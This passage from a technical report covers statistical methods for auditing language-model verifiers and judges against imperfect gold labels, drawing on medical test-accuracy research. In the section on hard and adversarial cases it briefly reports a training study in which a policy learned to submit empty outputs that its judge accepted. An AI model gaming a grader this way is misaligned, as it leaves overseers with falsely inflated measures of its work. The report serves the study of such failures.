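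Dependent errors do more harm. In the earlier table where the gold errors overlapped heavily with the verifier's, annotators labelled 544 of the 560 accepted outputs as correct. Even with the right gold sensitivity and specificity, the correction gives an impossible false-positive rate of −0.2% and a recall of 93.5%. The uncorrected figures, 4.0% and 90.4%, were closer to the true 5% and 90%.

An auditor can at least see that an impossible result is wrong. With the milder overlap from the same section, which produced 27 measured false positives, the corrected false-positive rate is 2.8%. This looks plausible but is little more than half the true rate, and the uncorrected 6.8% was closer.

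### Results on simulated and clinical data

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared the Staquet correction with one they attribute to Brenner. They drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000 patients, with 30% of patients ill and the two tests' errors independent. The Staquet correction recovered the true sensitivity and specificity whether the reference was better than, worse than or as good as the new test. They recommend more than 200 patients when the reference is worse. The Brenner correction did worse than no correction.

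The Brenner result probably comes from a misunderstanding. Sherwin believes that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues misread Brenner's equations, which predict the measured rates from the true ones, as equations for the true rates. The algebra supports this, because their "Brenner" formula for sensitivity is the previous section's formula for measured recall with the measured rates in place of the true ones. It therefore applies the distortion a second time. On the running example, it changes the measured recall of 87.2% to 84.6%, further from the true 90%. The simulations are good evidence for the Staquet correction under independence, but they provide little evidence about Brenner's own work.

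Even with independent errors, the Staquet correction can fail when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients are ill. At a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was about 5 trillion. Auditors could have the same problem on very hard tasks, where few outputs are correct. If 5% of 200 outputs are correct, annotators with the usual error rates label about 19 outputs correct, and the formula subtracts 10 as expected mistakes. This leaves a denominator of about 9, with a standard deviation of about 4, so in some samples it will be close to zero or negative.

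Both corrections failed when the researchers introduced a positive correlation between the errors of the test and those of the reference. The Staquet version did reasonably well only when the correlation was close to zero.

In one of their clinical examples, borrowed error rates led to an impossible estimate. The study tested fluorescent devices for detecting early decay in children's teeth, with visual inspection as the reference. The inspection's assumed sensitivity (79.6%) and specificity (79.9%) came from earlier research. But the examiner marked 92% of the teeth as decayed, and an examiner with those error rates would mark only about 80% even if every tooth were decayed. The correction therefore put the prevalence at 120%. Dependence between the devices and the inspection can't explain this, because the prevalence formula does not use the devices' results. The borrowed rates must have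 been wrong for this examiner or these teeth.

### Where the gold error rates come from

Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a test's accuracy is specific to the population in which it was measured. An annotator who labels 97% of school algebra solutions correctly may do far worse on competition proofs. Auditors can measure annotators' accuracy by mixing constructed cases with certified labels into the real outputs, but annotators may find those cases easier. It is safer to give a random subsample of the audit set a second, stronger review by reviewers who don't see the first label.

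The review's sampling error then carries over into the corrected false-positive rate. Suppose stronger reviewers judge 200 of the 1,000 outputs, of which about 120 are correct and 80 wrong. An estimate of gold sensitivity from 120 outputs has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Each point of error in that estimate moves the corrected rate by about 1.4 points, so error in the sensitivity estimate alone adds a standard error of about 2.2 points, or roughly ±4 points at 95% confidence. Having the original annotators label more outputs cannot reduce this error. To reduce the added standard error to one point, the stronger reviewers would have to judge about 560 correct outputs, nearly all of the 600 in the set.

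*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a variance formula with the same structure for the estimated share of correct outputs. The formula adds the sampling variance of the audit to the variances of the two gold error rates, then divides the total by (*s* + *c* − 1)². Poor labels make this divisor smaller, which magnifies every source of error in the total.

Published corrections sometimes leave this uncertainty out. In another of the clinical examples, correcting for the reference biopsy's two error rates, both taken from one earlier study, raised a cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% (95% interval 52% to 75%) to 89% (79% to 95%). The interval became narrower even though the two error rates were themselves uncertain.

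A simpler option is to count the verifier's mistakes directly on the random subsample of 200 outputs that received the stronger review. Auditors would expect to find that it accepted 4 of the 80 wrong ones. This estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, nearly the same as the corrected rate's, and doesn't require errors to be independent. For recall, the correction is more precise than the direct count if its assumptions hold. The correction is most useful when auditors know the gold error rates from a much larger sample of similar outputs.

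### Latent class models

Without a stronger review, auditors can try to estimate the error rates of the gold labels and the verifier together. Latent class models, such as the Dawid–Skene model described earlier, do this by fitting the prevalence and error rates to the pattern of verdicts and labels. Whether the data can single out one answer depends first on how the number of facts they provide compares with the number of unknowns, a count that Lewis and Torgerson set out.

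| Design | Independent facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and one annotator, one set of outputs | 3 | 5 |
| Verifier and one annotator, two sets of outputs | 6 | 6 |
| Verifier and two annotators, one set of outputs | 7 | 7 |

A verifier and one annotator can be treated as two annotators in the Dawid–Skene model. Their labels form four possible patterns, whose frequencies must sum to one. This leaves three independent frequencies, too few to determine the prevalence and four error rates. A second set of outputs adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence, for a total of six frequencies and six unknowns. Adding a second annotator instead doubles the number of patterns to eight, which gives seven independent frequencies, and adds two error rates, for a total of seven unknowns.

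The two-set design, named after the statisticians Hui and Walter, assumes that the sets differ in prevalence, that every error rate is the same in both, and that the errors are conditionally independent. In medicine, the difference in prevalence can be hard to arrange. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasite test in African livestock, planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. The infection turned out to be about equally common in both, so the researchers pooled them and relied on prior knowledge of the tests.

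Auditors can easily find two sets with different prevalence, such as easy and hard problems. But difficulty also changes the verifier's error rates, as Huang and colleagues found for answer checkers. This violates another assumption, that the error rates are the same in both sets.

Suppose the policy gets 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones right. The verifier's recall is 90% on the easy set and 80% on the hard set, and its false-positive rate is 5% on both. The annotators have their usual error rates, and all errors are independent. Solving the Hui–Walter equations for these figures gives one recall for both sets, 92%, which is higher than the true recall on either, and a gold specificity of 87% instead of 95%. The solution fits the observed proportions exactly, so no check of fit could reveal these errors.

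### Dependence in latent class models

Even with more annotators, the correction still requires independent errors. A faulty answer key or a well-hidden mistake can violate this assumption by misleading the verifier and every annotator at once. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, describe a similar problem in medicine, where severe infections are easier for every test to detect.

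A model can include dependence by adding terms, but each term adds an unknown. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, added such terms for two blood tests that measure the same biological process. Its four tests supply 15 facts for nine basic unknowns. The design with a verifier and two annotators has only as many facts as basic unknowns, so auditors who add a term would have to fix another value or supply prior information about it.

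The data also don't reliably show which terms to add. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which had correlated errors among ill patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence and applied the usual checks of fit. The checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests as dependent 50% to 65% of the time. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the correlated tests, with a median error of 9 percentage points. The Dawid–Skene model likewise overestimates the accuracy of annotators who share mistakes, and in an audit it would do the same for a verifier and an annotator who share them.

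Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because the more general model lost little precision in their simulations. But those simulations used five tests, and few verifier audits could include that many. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found large improvements over the independence model when they specified the right pairs of dependent tests in advance. When they had the model find the pairs, it often failed to reach stable estimates if the dependence was complex.

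Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suggest using a latent class model when the Staquet correction gives an impossible value, because the model keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. But an impossible value can be a useful warning that the gold error rates are wrong or the errors overlap. The latent class model can hide that warning, since it may report a false-positive rate close to zero where the Staquet correction would have given −0.2%.

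Bayesian versions let auditors enter what they know about the gold labels as a range of likely values instead of a single number, and the final interval reflects that range. Lewis and Torgerson insist that auditors justify the range with evidence, because the result depends heavily on it when the data alone can't determine an answer.

### Corrections that take the gold labels as true

Several recent papers correct language-model evaluations for judge error, but most of them solve a different problem. They start from a 1978 formula by Rogan and Gladen:

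share of outputs that are correct = (share accepted − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the running example, this gives (0.56 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 60%. The algebra resembles the correction above, but here the verifier's error rates are inputs for correcting the policy's score, and they still have to come from gold labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and a way to decide how many correct and wrong outputs people should label. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, also take human labels as true. They use a small set of these labels and a large set of judge verdicts to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They found that the test was considerably less able to recognise an acceptable model when the judge's error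 rates had to be estimated than when they were known.

If the human labels are wrong, these methods estimate the share of outputs that people would label as correct. With the biased rates from the independent table (87.2% and 8.8%), the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 60.2%, exactly the share that the annotators labelled as correct. This is close to the true 60% only by coincidence.

Collecting more verdicts from the judge does not correct for wrong gold labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate while keeping the judge's error rates within limits set by human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. They also proved that if the assumed error rates are fixed at slightly wrong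 values, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data is added. Wrong gold labels that shift the measured error rates would cause the same kind of bias.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* deals with both layers. Its main analysis takes human labels as true. Its appendix first corrects the judge's rates for human error, assuming conditional independence, and notes that a single noisy label per output is generally not enough when the labels' reliability is unknown. Even with perfect labels, calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than auditing the model directly for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings on a text benchmark, and for none of the 56 on a benchmark with images.

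### Reporting a range

Auditors who cannot defend the assumption that errors are independent can drop it and report the full range of values that the data allow. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) applies this approach, called partial identification, to medical tests. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain that the range is finite because the accuracy of two tests limits how strongly their errors can overlap.

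In the independent table, the verifier accepted 35.2 outputs that annotators labelled wrong. From the known gold error rates, we can calculate that annotators labelled 18 correct outputs wrong and 20 wrong outputs correct, but we don't know which of these the verifier accepted. If it accepted all 18 and none of the 20, it made 35.2 − 18 = 17.2 false positives. If it accepted none of the 18 and all of the 20, it made 35.2 + 20 = 55.2. The false-positive rate is therefore between 4.3% and 13.8%. Chavoshi and colleagues used the same reasoning in reverse to find the range of measured rates that a known true rate could produce.

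The next table applies different assumptions to the two versions of the example. The true false-positive rate is 5% in both versions, and the ranges leave out sampling error.

| Assumption about the gold labels | Independent errors | Heavily overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Sensitivity 97%, independent errors | 5.0% | −0.2% |
| Sensitivity 96–98%, independent errors | 3.6–6.3% | −1.8–1.3% |
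| Sensitivity 97%, any overlap | 4.3–13.8% | 0–9.0% |
| Sensitivity 96–98%, any overlap | 2.8–13.9% | 0–9.1% |

Gold specificity is 95% in every row except the top one. Only the rows that allow any overlap include the true rate in both columns.

Auditors can narrow the range if they can defend a weaker assumption than independence. Shared answer keys and shared difficulty usually make gold errors more likely where the verifier errs. If auditors can rule out that gold errors are less likely there, the Staquet figure becomes the lower limit, and the range for the independent table is 5.0% to 13.8%. When errors overlap in this way, the corrected false-positive rate is a poor best guess because it is the lowest value possible.

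Another option is to try several strengths of dependence within the possible range, as Fanshawe and colleagues recommend. In their example, 1,309 patients took the same bowel cancer test twice. If the two tests' errors were independent, at least one test should have been positive in 99.0% of the patients with cancer. Assumed correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 lowered this to 96.8%, 94.5% and 92.2%. The observed figure rests on only ten cancer cases, but at 90% it was below all of these, so a range of assumptions that looks cautious can still be too narrow.

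Even a wide range can settle some decisions. If auditors would accept any verifier with a false-positive rate below 15%, a range of 4.3% to 13.8% is good enough, leaving aside sampling error, but if they need to know whether the rate is below 5%, they need better labels. The upper limit is high partly because annotators labelled 20 wrong outputs correct. Any of these may be among the 525 outputs that both the annotators and the verifier accepted, and a review of disagreements alone would miss those that are.

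## How independent must gold labels be of the grader being audited?

Gold labels can depend on the verifier in some ways, but they must not repeat many of its mistakes. An audit finds an error only where the verdict and the label differ, so it misses every error they share. The verifier in the running example makes only 20 false positives. If annotators repeat 4 of them, the measured false-positive rate is 4.0% instead of 5%, even if every other label is right. The usual correction cannot recover the missing errors, so auditors have to prevent shared errors or search for them.

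### Where shared errors come from

- **The same reference answer.** Annotators who use the verifier's answer key inherit its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL tasks, which ask a model to turn a question into a database query. If the reference query is wrong, a verifier and an annotator who both rely on it will accept an output that matches it.
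- **The same tests.** The original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that the extended tests rejected. An auditor who reran the original tests to get gold labels would have missed every false positive that Zhang's MBPP audit confirmed.
- **The same kind of model.** Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, because language models supplied some of its gold labels. The labels for its factuality questions, for example, come from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, so a GPT or Claude judge would be scored partly against its own family.
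- **A visible verdict.** Annotators who know the verdict may search harder for evidence that supports it. Pavlou and colleagues describe a 1975 study that compared ultrasound with X-rays of the veins for detecting blood clots. The study gave no sign that doctors read the X-rays without knowing the ultrasound result, which may have swayed them.
- **Help from a similar model.** Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that GPT-4 seemed far more accurate when the people who made the gold labels had seen its suggestions first.

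### Incorporation bias and unblinded review

Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the test under study forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of scans for blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. If a scan misled the surgeon, the study would count the scan as correct.

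Software audits can easily do the same. EvalPlus's rule that a program must pass both the original and the extra tests works well for finding wrong programs that the original tests accepted. But if the original suite is the verifier under audit, every program it rejects automatically gets the label "wrong". In the running example, all 60 false negatives would get that label, and measured recall would be 540 out of 540, or 100%, whatever the true figure. Auditors who want to measure recall should send programs that pass the extra tests but fail the original ones to an expert.

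The second problem, reading the reference standard with knowledge of the test result, is called diagnostic review bias. The evidence on the size of both problems is weak. Pavlou and colleagues report two reviews that used the diagnostic odds ratio to compare medical studies with and without particular flaws. For a verifier, this ratio is the odds that it accepts a correct output divided by the odds that it accepts a wrong one. In the running example, it is (540 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 380), or 171.

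Studies with incorporation bias had odds ratios 1.4 times as high as other studies, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.8. If recall stayed at 90%, a factor of 1.4 would make an actual false-positive rate of 5% look like 3.6%. At the ends of the interval, it would look like 7.0% or 1.8%, so the data are consistent with anything from no exaggeration to severe exaggeration.

For studies without blinding, one review found a factor of 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) and the other 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9). Pavlou and colleagues list these figures under the reverse problem, where someone interprets the test under study while knowing the reference result, so they are only indirect evidence of how seeing a verdict affects annotators. Labelling experiments measure that effect more directly.

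### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as highlighted answers on the form.

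The unaided group chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. The groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, so disclosing that they came from an AI did not prevent the increase. All five workers agreed with a suggestion 8% of the time without help and 38% when the form highlighted it.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the two sets of labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen its suggestions. Some of the increase could come from better labels, because a suggestion can point out a theme that a reader missed. But nobody had independently established the right answers, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better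 labels and how much from annotators copying the model. An audit that used such labels would have the same problem.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect among four policy experts, who may be harder to sway than online workers. Each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two interview transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44.0% against the unaided labels to 71.4% against the aided ones, and its recall rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the study used only four transcripts, and different experts labelled each one in the two conditions. The effect may also be smaller in mathematics and code, which leave less room for interpretation.

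The experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. The online workers were slower with suggestions, partly because they also had to rate them. An auditor who gives experts a model's labels may therefore save time but get gold labels that are less independent of the model.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) is more reassuring. Its annotators corrected many suggestions, and the share they accepted hardly changed as they worked (from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another), which suggests that they did not become more trusting with practice. The suggestions may still have influenced them from the start, and ruling that out would require a comparison with unaided labels.

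Auditors can benefit from a model's help if annotators record their own judgments before seeing its output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, used this order. The model's output still helped annotators notice clues they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. An audit that follows this order should keep the first labels, because only those are independent of the model.

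### How often model judges make the same mistakes

A model that labels outputs without seeing the verifier's verdict can't anchor on it, so auditors might use a second model instead of people. But if the verifier is also a model, the second one probably isn't independent enough, even if it comes from another company. In Kohli's study, nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

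All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Item difficulty explains little of this overlap, because the average correlation fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that people found about equally hard. Different prompts barely changed the correlation between the judges' actual errors, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

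In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well newer models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Five smaller open-weight models were 66% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.20. Further training of three small models with the algorithm used in RLVR did not raise their correlation, so that kind of training alone is unlikely to explain the higher correlation among the larger models.

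Wrong gold labels may account for part of the 0.56. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose the judges err independently on 6% of pairs and 2.5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge appears to err on 8.2% of pairs, and the apparent correlation is 0.25, although the judges share no errors beyond chance. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random to test this effect, and the correlation barely changed. But they tested only the open-weight judges, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels matter less. Their data also came from RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Kohli avoided.

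For an audit, the number of shared errors matters more than the correlation. If two judges have error rates *a* and *b* and their errors have a correlation *r*, the share of outputs on which both are wrong is:

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a verifier and a gold judge each err on 80 of 1,000 outputs. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 6 outputs. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. With that correlation, both would be wrong on about 37 outputs, and the audit would miss almost half of the verifier's errors because the gold judge made them too.

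A weaker model would not solve the problem. A judge that is wrong on 34% of outputs repeats many of the verifier's mistakes by chance, even though the correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. The formula gives about 36 shared errors, nearly the same as before, and the weaker judge would also mislabel about 300 outputs that the verifier got right. A panel of eleven models of both kinds raised the effective votes to 3.83, but its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

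### Relabelling only the disagreements

Auditors who suspect errors in their gold labels often ask an expert to relabel only the cases where the verifier and the label disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. The reviews of AutoVerifier and JEV described earlier relied mostly on this method.

The method can mislead even if the expert is perfect. In the earlier table where gold errors overlapped heavily with the verifier's, the verifier disagreed with the gold labels on 74 outputs. It had accepted 16 outputs labelled wrong, of which 6 were really correct, and rejected 58 labelled correct, of which 10 were really wrong. The expert corrects all 16 mistaken labels (6 + 10).

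| | Before the review | After the review | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong gold labels** | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| **False-positive rate** | 4.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| **Recall** | 90.4% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| **Precision** | 97.1% | 98.2% | 96.4% |

The expert's corrections made the labels more accurate but all three estimates less accurate. They removed the 16 gold errors that had counted against the verifier and left the 22 that favoured it, which were 10 wrong outputs that both the verifier and the annotators accepted and 12 correct ones that both rejected. Nobody rechecked those 22, so the estimated false-positive rate is now 10 out of 402, half the true rate.

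Reviewing disagreements works well if the gold errors are independent of the verifier's. In the table with independent errors, the same perfect review changes the measured false-positive rate from 8.8% to 4.7% and recall from 87.2% to 90.3%, both close to the true values. But auditors can't tell from this review whether the errors are independent.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* shows how flattering the result can be. For a second bacterium that the test also detects, sensitivity was 91% and specificity 96% against the reference method. After the researchers retested the discordant specimens with a third method, both figures were 100%. (The published counts don't quite add up. The test was positive on 12 specimens before this step and 14 after it, which relabelling the reference cannot explain.)

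Other medical researchers investigate disagreements without changing their main results. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new test's result in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers noted that this did not establish which result was correct, and they did not reclassify any results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also reports its follow-up tests separately.

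Rechecking a random sample of agreements as well corrects this problem. In the overlapping table, the verifier accepted 544 outputs that annotators labelled correct, and 10 of these are wrong. An expert who reviews 200 of the 544 should find about 3.7 of the wrong ones on average. Each reviewed output represents 2.72 of the 544, so the expected estimate is 10. Its standard error is about 4 outputs, or one percentage point of the false-positive rate. A sample of 50 would be too small, because it would contain none of the 10 wrong outputs 38% of the time. Estimating recall requires a similar sample of the 382 outputs that the verifier rejected and annotators labelled wrong.

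The expert should not know which cases are agreements, and needs a different source of evidence from the one used for the first labels. An expert who checks the sample against the same faulty answer key will confirm the shared errors.

### Experts who rule on an agent's challenges

One argument for letting a model influence gold labels is that unaided experts can be poor annotators. *DeepFact* tested experts on research reports written by AI systems, where checking one claim can take hours. The experts were doctoral students who had published in the field of each report they checked. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, and the experts judged only 60.8% of them correctly.

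The experts then did three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger AI agent. When the agent disagreed with the current label, it had to supply evidence, and the expert decided whether that evidence was better than the reasons recorded for the label. Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to 80.4% after the first round and 90.9% after the third. The three rounds together took about a third of the total expert time.

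The published percentages for the first round imply these counts:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert wrong, agent right** | 40 | 32 |
| **Expert right, agent wrong** | 23 | 19 |
| **Both right** | 64 | 64 |
| **Both wrong** | 16 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the experts did more than copy the agent. The agent alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%, and experts who always deferred to it would have scored the same. The actual experts reached 80% because they usually accepted the agent's good challenges and rejected its bad ones.

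The last row shows the weakness of discrepant analysis again, since the experts corrected none of the 16 errors that they shared with the agent. Only 13 errors of any kind remained after the third round, so the experts must have corrected at least 3 of those 16 with the help of later agents. Using a series of different agents can therefore expose errors that a single agent would miss.

The known-answer claims were unsupported far more often than the other claims in the test set. The researchers made 120 of the 143 by inserting an error into a real sentence, so calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the other claims were unsupported. Some of the gain could therefore come from experts growing more suspicious, and separate accuracy figures for the 120 false claims and the 23 sound ones would help show whether it did. The experts also reread the same claims in every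 round, and no comparison group reread them without an agent.

The finished labels may favour the agents that helped make them. The challengers in the second and third rounds were two versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own agent. They scored 83.4% and 87.2% on the resulting benchmark, while the best outside system scored 69.1%. Taking part didn't guarantee a high score, since the first challenger scored only 68.8%. But the researchers acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to a challenger's style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

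Further tests would help to show whether the experts were becoming more accurate or only agreeing more with the agent. One test would add a control group that spends the same time rereading the claims without an agent. Another would give experts well-argued but wrong challenges on a random share of claims, to measure how often a persuasive argument misleads them. The 4 bad challenges that they accepted out of 23 are too few to give a precise rate.

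In the third test, new experts who have seen no agent's output would label a random sample of ordinary claims, including some on which the first experts and the agent had agreed. If the final labels match the new experts' labels more often than the original labels do, the improvement is probably real. The new experts would need far more time per claim than the first group had, or their own mistakes would obscure the difference.

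## What do hard and adversarial cases do to the estimates?

Auditors often add difficult outputs to an audit set because a random sample contains few verifier errors. In the running example, a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 outputs would include about two false positives, and about one in eight such samples would include none. Adding difficult outputs gives auditors more errors to study, but it also changes the measured recall and false-positive rate. Auditors can correct for this only if they know how the added outputs were chosen.

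Auditors have another reason to look beyond an ordinary sample, because training reinforces false positives along with correct outputs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty outputs that the judge accepted. A policy may rarely produce such outputs before training, so a random sample could easily miss the weakness. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits of fixed outputs understate this danger, although nobody has measured it directly. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, lists "false positives under search" as a separate measure because they show where training is likely to push the policy.

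### Spectrum bias in medicine

A diagnostic test usually detects advanced disease more easily than mild disease, so its measured accuracy depends on which patients are in the study. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem, which became known as spectrum bias, in 1978, after several promising new tests had performed worse than expected in ordinary practice.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, demonstrated the effect by scoring the same antibody tests twice on blood samples from 856 residents of a German county. Their reference standard measured how strongly each sample blocked the virus, and a reading of 20 or more counted as positive. The first scoring used every sample, and the second left out the 241 borderline samples with readings between 1 and 100.

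| Test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, no borderline samples | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, no borderline samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| In-house test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Roche, spike | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The YHLO test missed 14.7% of the positive samples in the full set but only 4.1% once the borderline samples were removed. Specificity hardly changed because it was already close to 100%. The figures without borderline samples resembled those published by manufacturers, who early in the pandemic had mostly tested blood from patients with symptoms and a confirmed infection, and blood taken before the virus existed. Einhauser and colleagues chose the cut-offs for "borderline" in advance and ran the comparison only once, so they did not search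 for a dramatic example.

A harder group of patients can raise a test's sensitivity while lowering its specificity. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) studied the cervical smear test in 1,781 women. Among women who came for routine screening, sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 94%. Among women whose earlier smears had shown abnormalities, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 60%. Part of the difference probably arose because the people reading the smears knew the women's histories. When pathologists reread the smears without that information, specificity in the second group was 77%.

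Elie and Coste call any such difference a spectrum effect, and reserve "spectrum bias" for cases where the strength of a test result as evidence also changes. They measure that strength with the likelihood ratio, which for a positive result is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The ratio was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in women with earlier abnormalities, so a positive smear was much weaker evidence of disease in the second group.

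Verifiers show the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that judged answers without an answer key. It rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. The share of wrong answers the verifier accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. An audit of a weak model's outputs would have predicted the 83% rate poorly.

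### Ordinary and hard outputs in the running example

Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 outputs are hard to judge, and 60% of both the hard and the ordinary outputs are correct. The verifier's recall falls from 96% on ordinary outputs to 72% on hard ones, and its false-positive rate rises from 2% to 14%.

| | Ordinary | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, accepted** | 432 | 108 | 540 |
| **Correct, rejected** | 18 | 42 | 60 |
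| **Wrong, accepted** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Wrong, rejected** | 294 | 86 | 380 |
| **Recall** | 96% | 72% | 90% |
| **False-positive rate** | 2% | 14% | 5% |

The hard quarter of outputs contains 70% of the verifier's false acceptances and 70% of its false rejections. The verifier's performance also shows spectrum bias in Elie and Coste's sense. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 48 for ordinary outputs and about 5 for hard ones, and precision falls from 98.6% to 88.5%.

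Now suppose auditors build a set of 1,000 outputs, half ordinary and half hard. The verifier accepts 288 of the 300 correct ordinary outputs and 216 of the 300 correct hard ones, so measured recall is 504 out of 600, or 84%. It accepts 4 of the 200 wrong ordinary outputs and 28 of the 200 wrong hard ones, so the false-positive rate is 32 out of 400, or 8%. Precision is 504 out of 536, or 94.0%. The verifier looks worse on all three measures than it does in ordinary use, even though every gold label is right.

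The auditors can recover the natural figures because they know the natural shares. Ordinary outputs make up 75% of the policy's work but 50% of the audit set, so each one counts 1.5 times. Hard outputs make up 25% of the work and 50% of the set, so each counts half. The accepted correct outputs then number 288 × 1.5 + 216 × 0.5 = 540, and the false positives number 4 × 1.5 + 28 × 0.5 = 20, as in the original table. (Einhauser and colleagues used the same kind of weighting, because their 856 samples contained nearly every positive from a study of 4,185 people but only a fraction of the negatives.)

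These two weights are enough only if the auditors draw at random within each group. If they also choose equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, they need to know how often the policy is right on each kind of problem. Suppose it gets 500 of the 750 ordinary outputs right but only 100 of the 250 hard ones. The overall prevalence is still 60% and the verifier is unchanged, but its recall is now 92% and its false-positive rate 6.5%. The rates differ because hard outputs make up a smaller share of the correct outputs and a larger share of the wrong ones than before.

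Adding hard cases improves the overall estimate only slightly. With 200 labels, a plain random sample contains about 80 wrong outputs and 4 false positives, and the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. A half-and-half sample contains about 6 false positives, and the reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The estimate for hard outputs alone improves more, with its standard error falling from 7.8 points to 5.5.

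### Cases that cannot be reweighted

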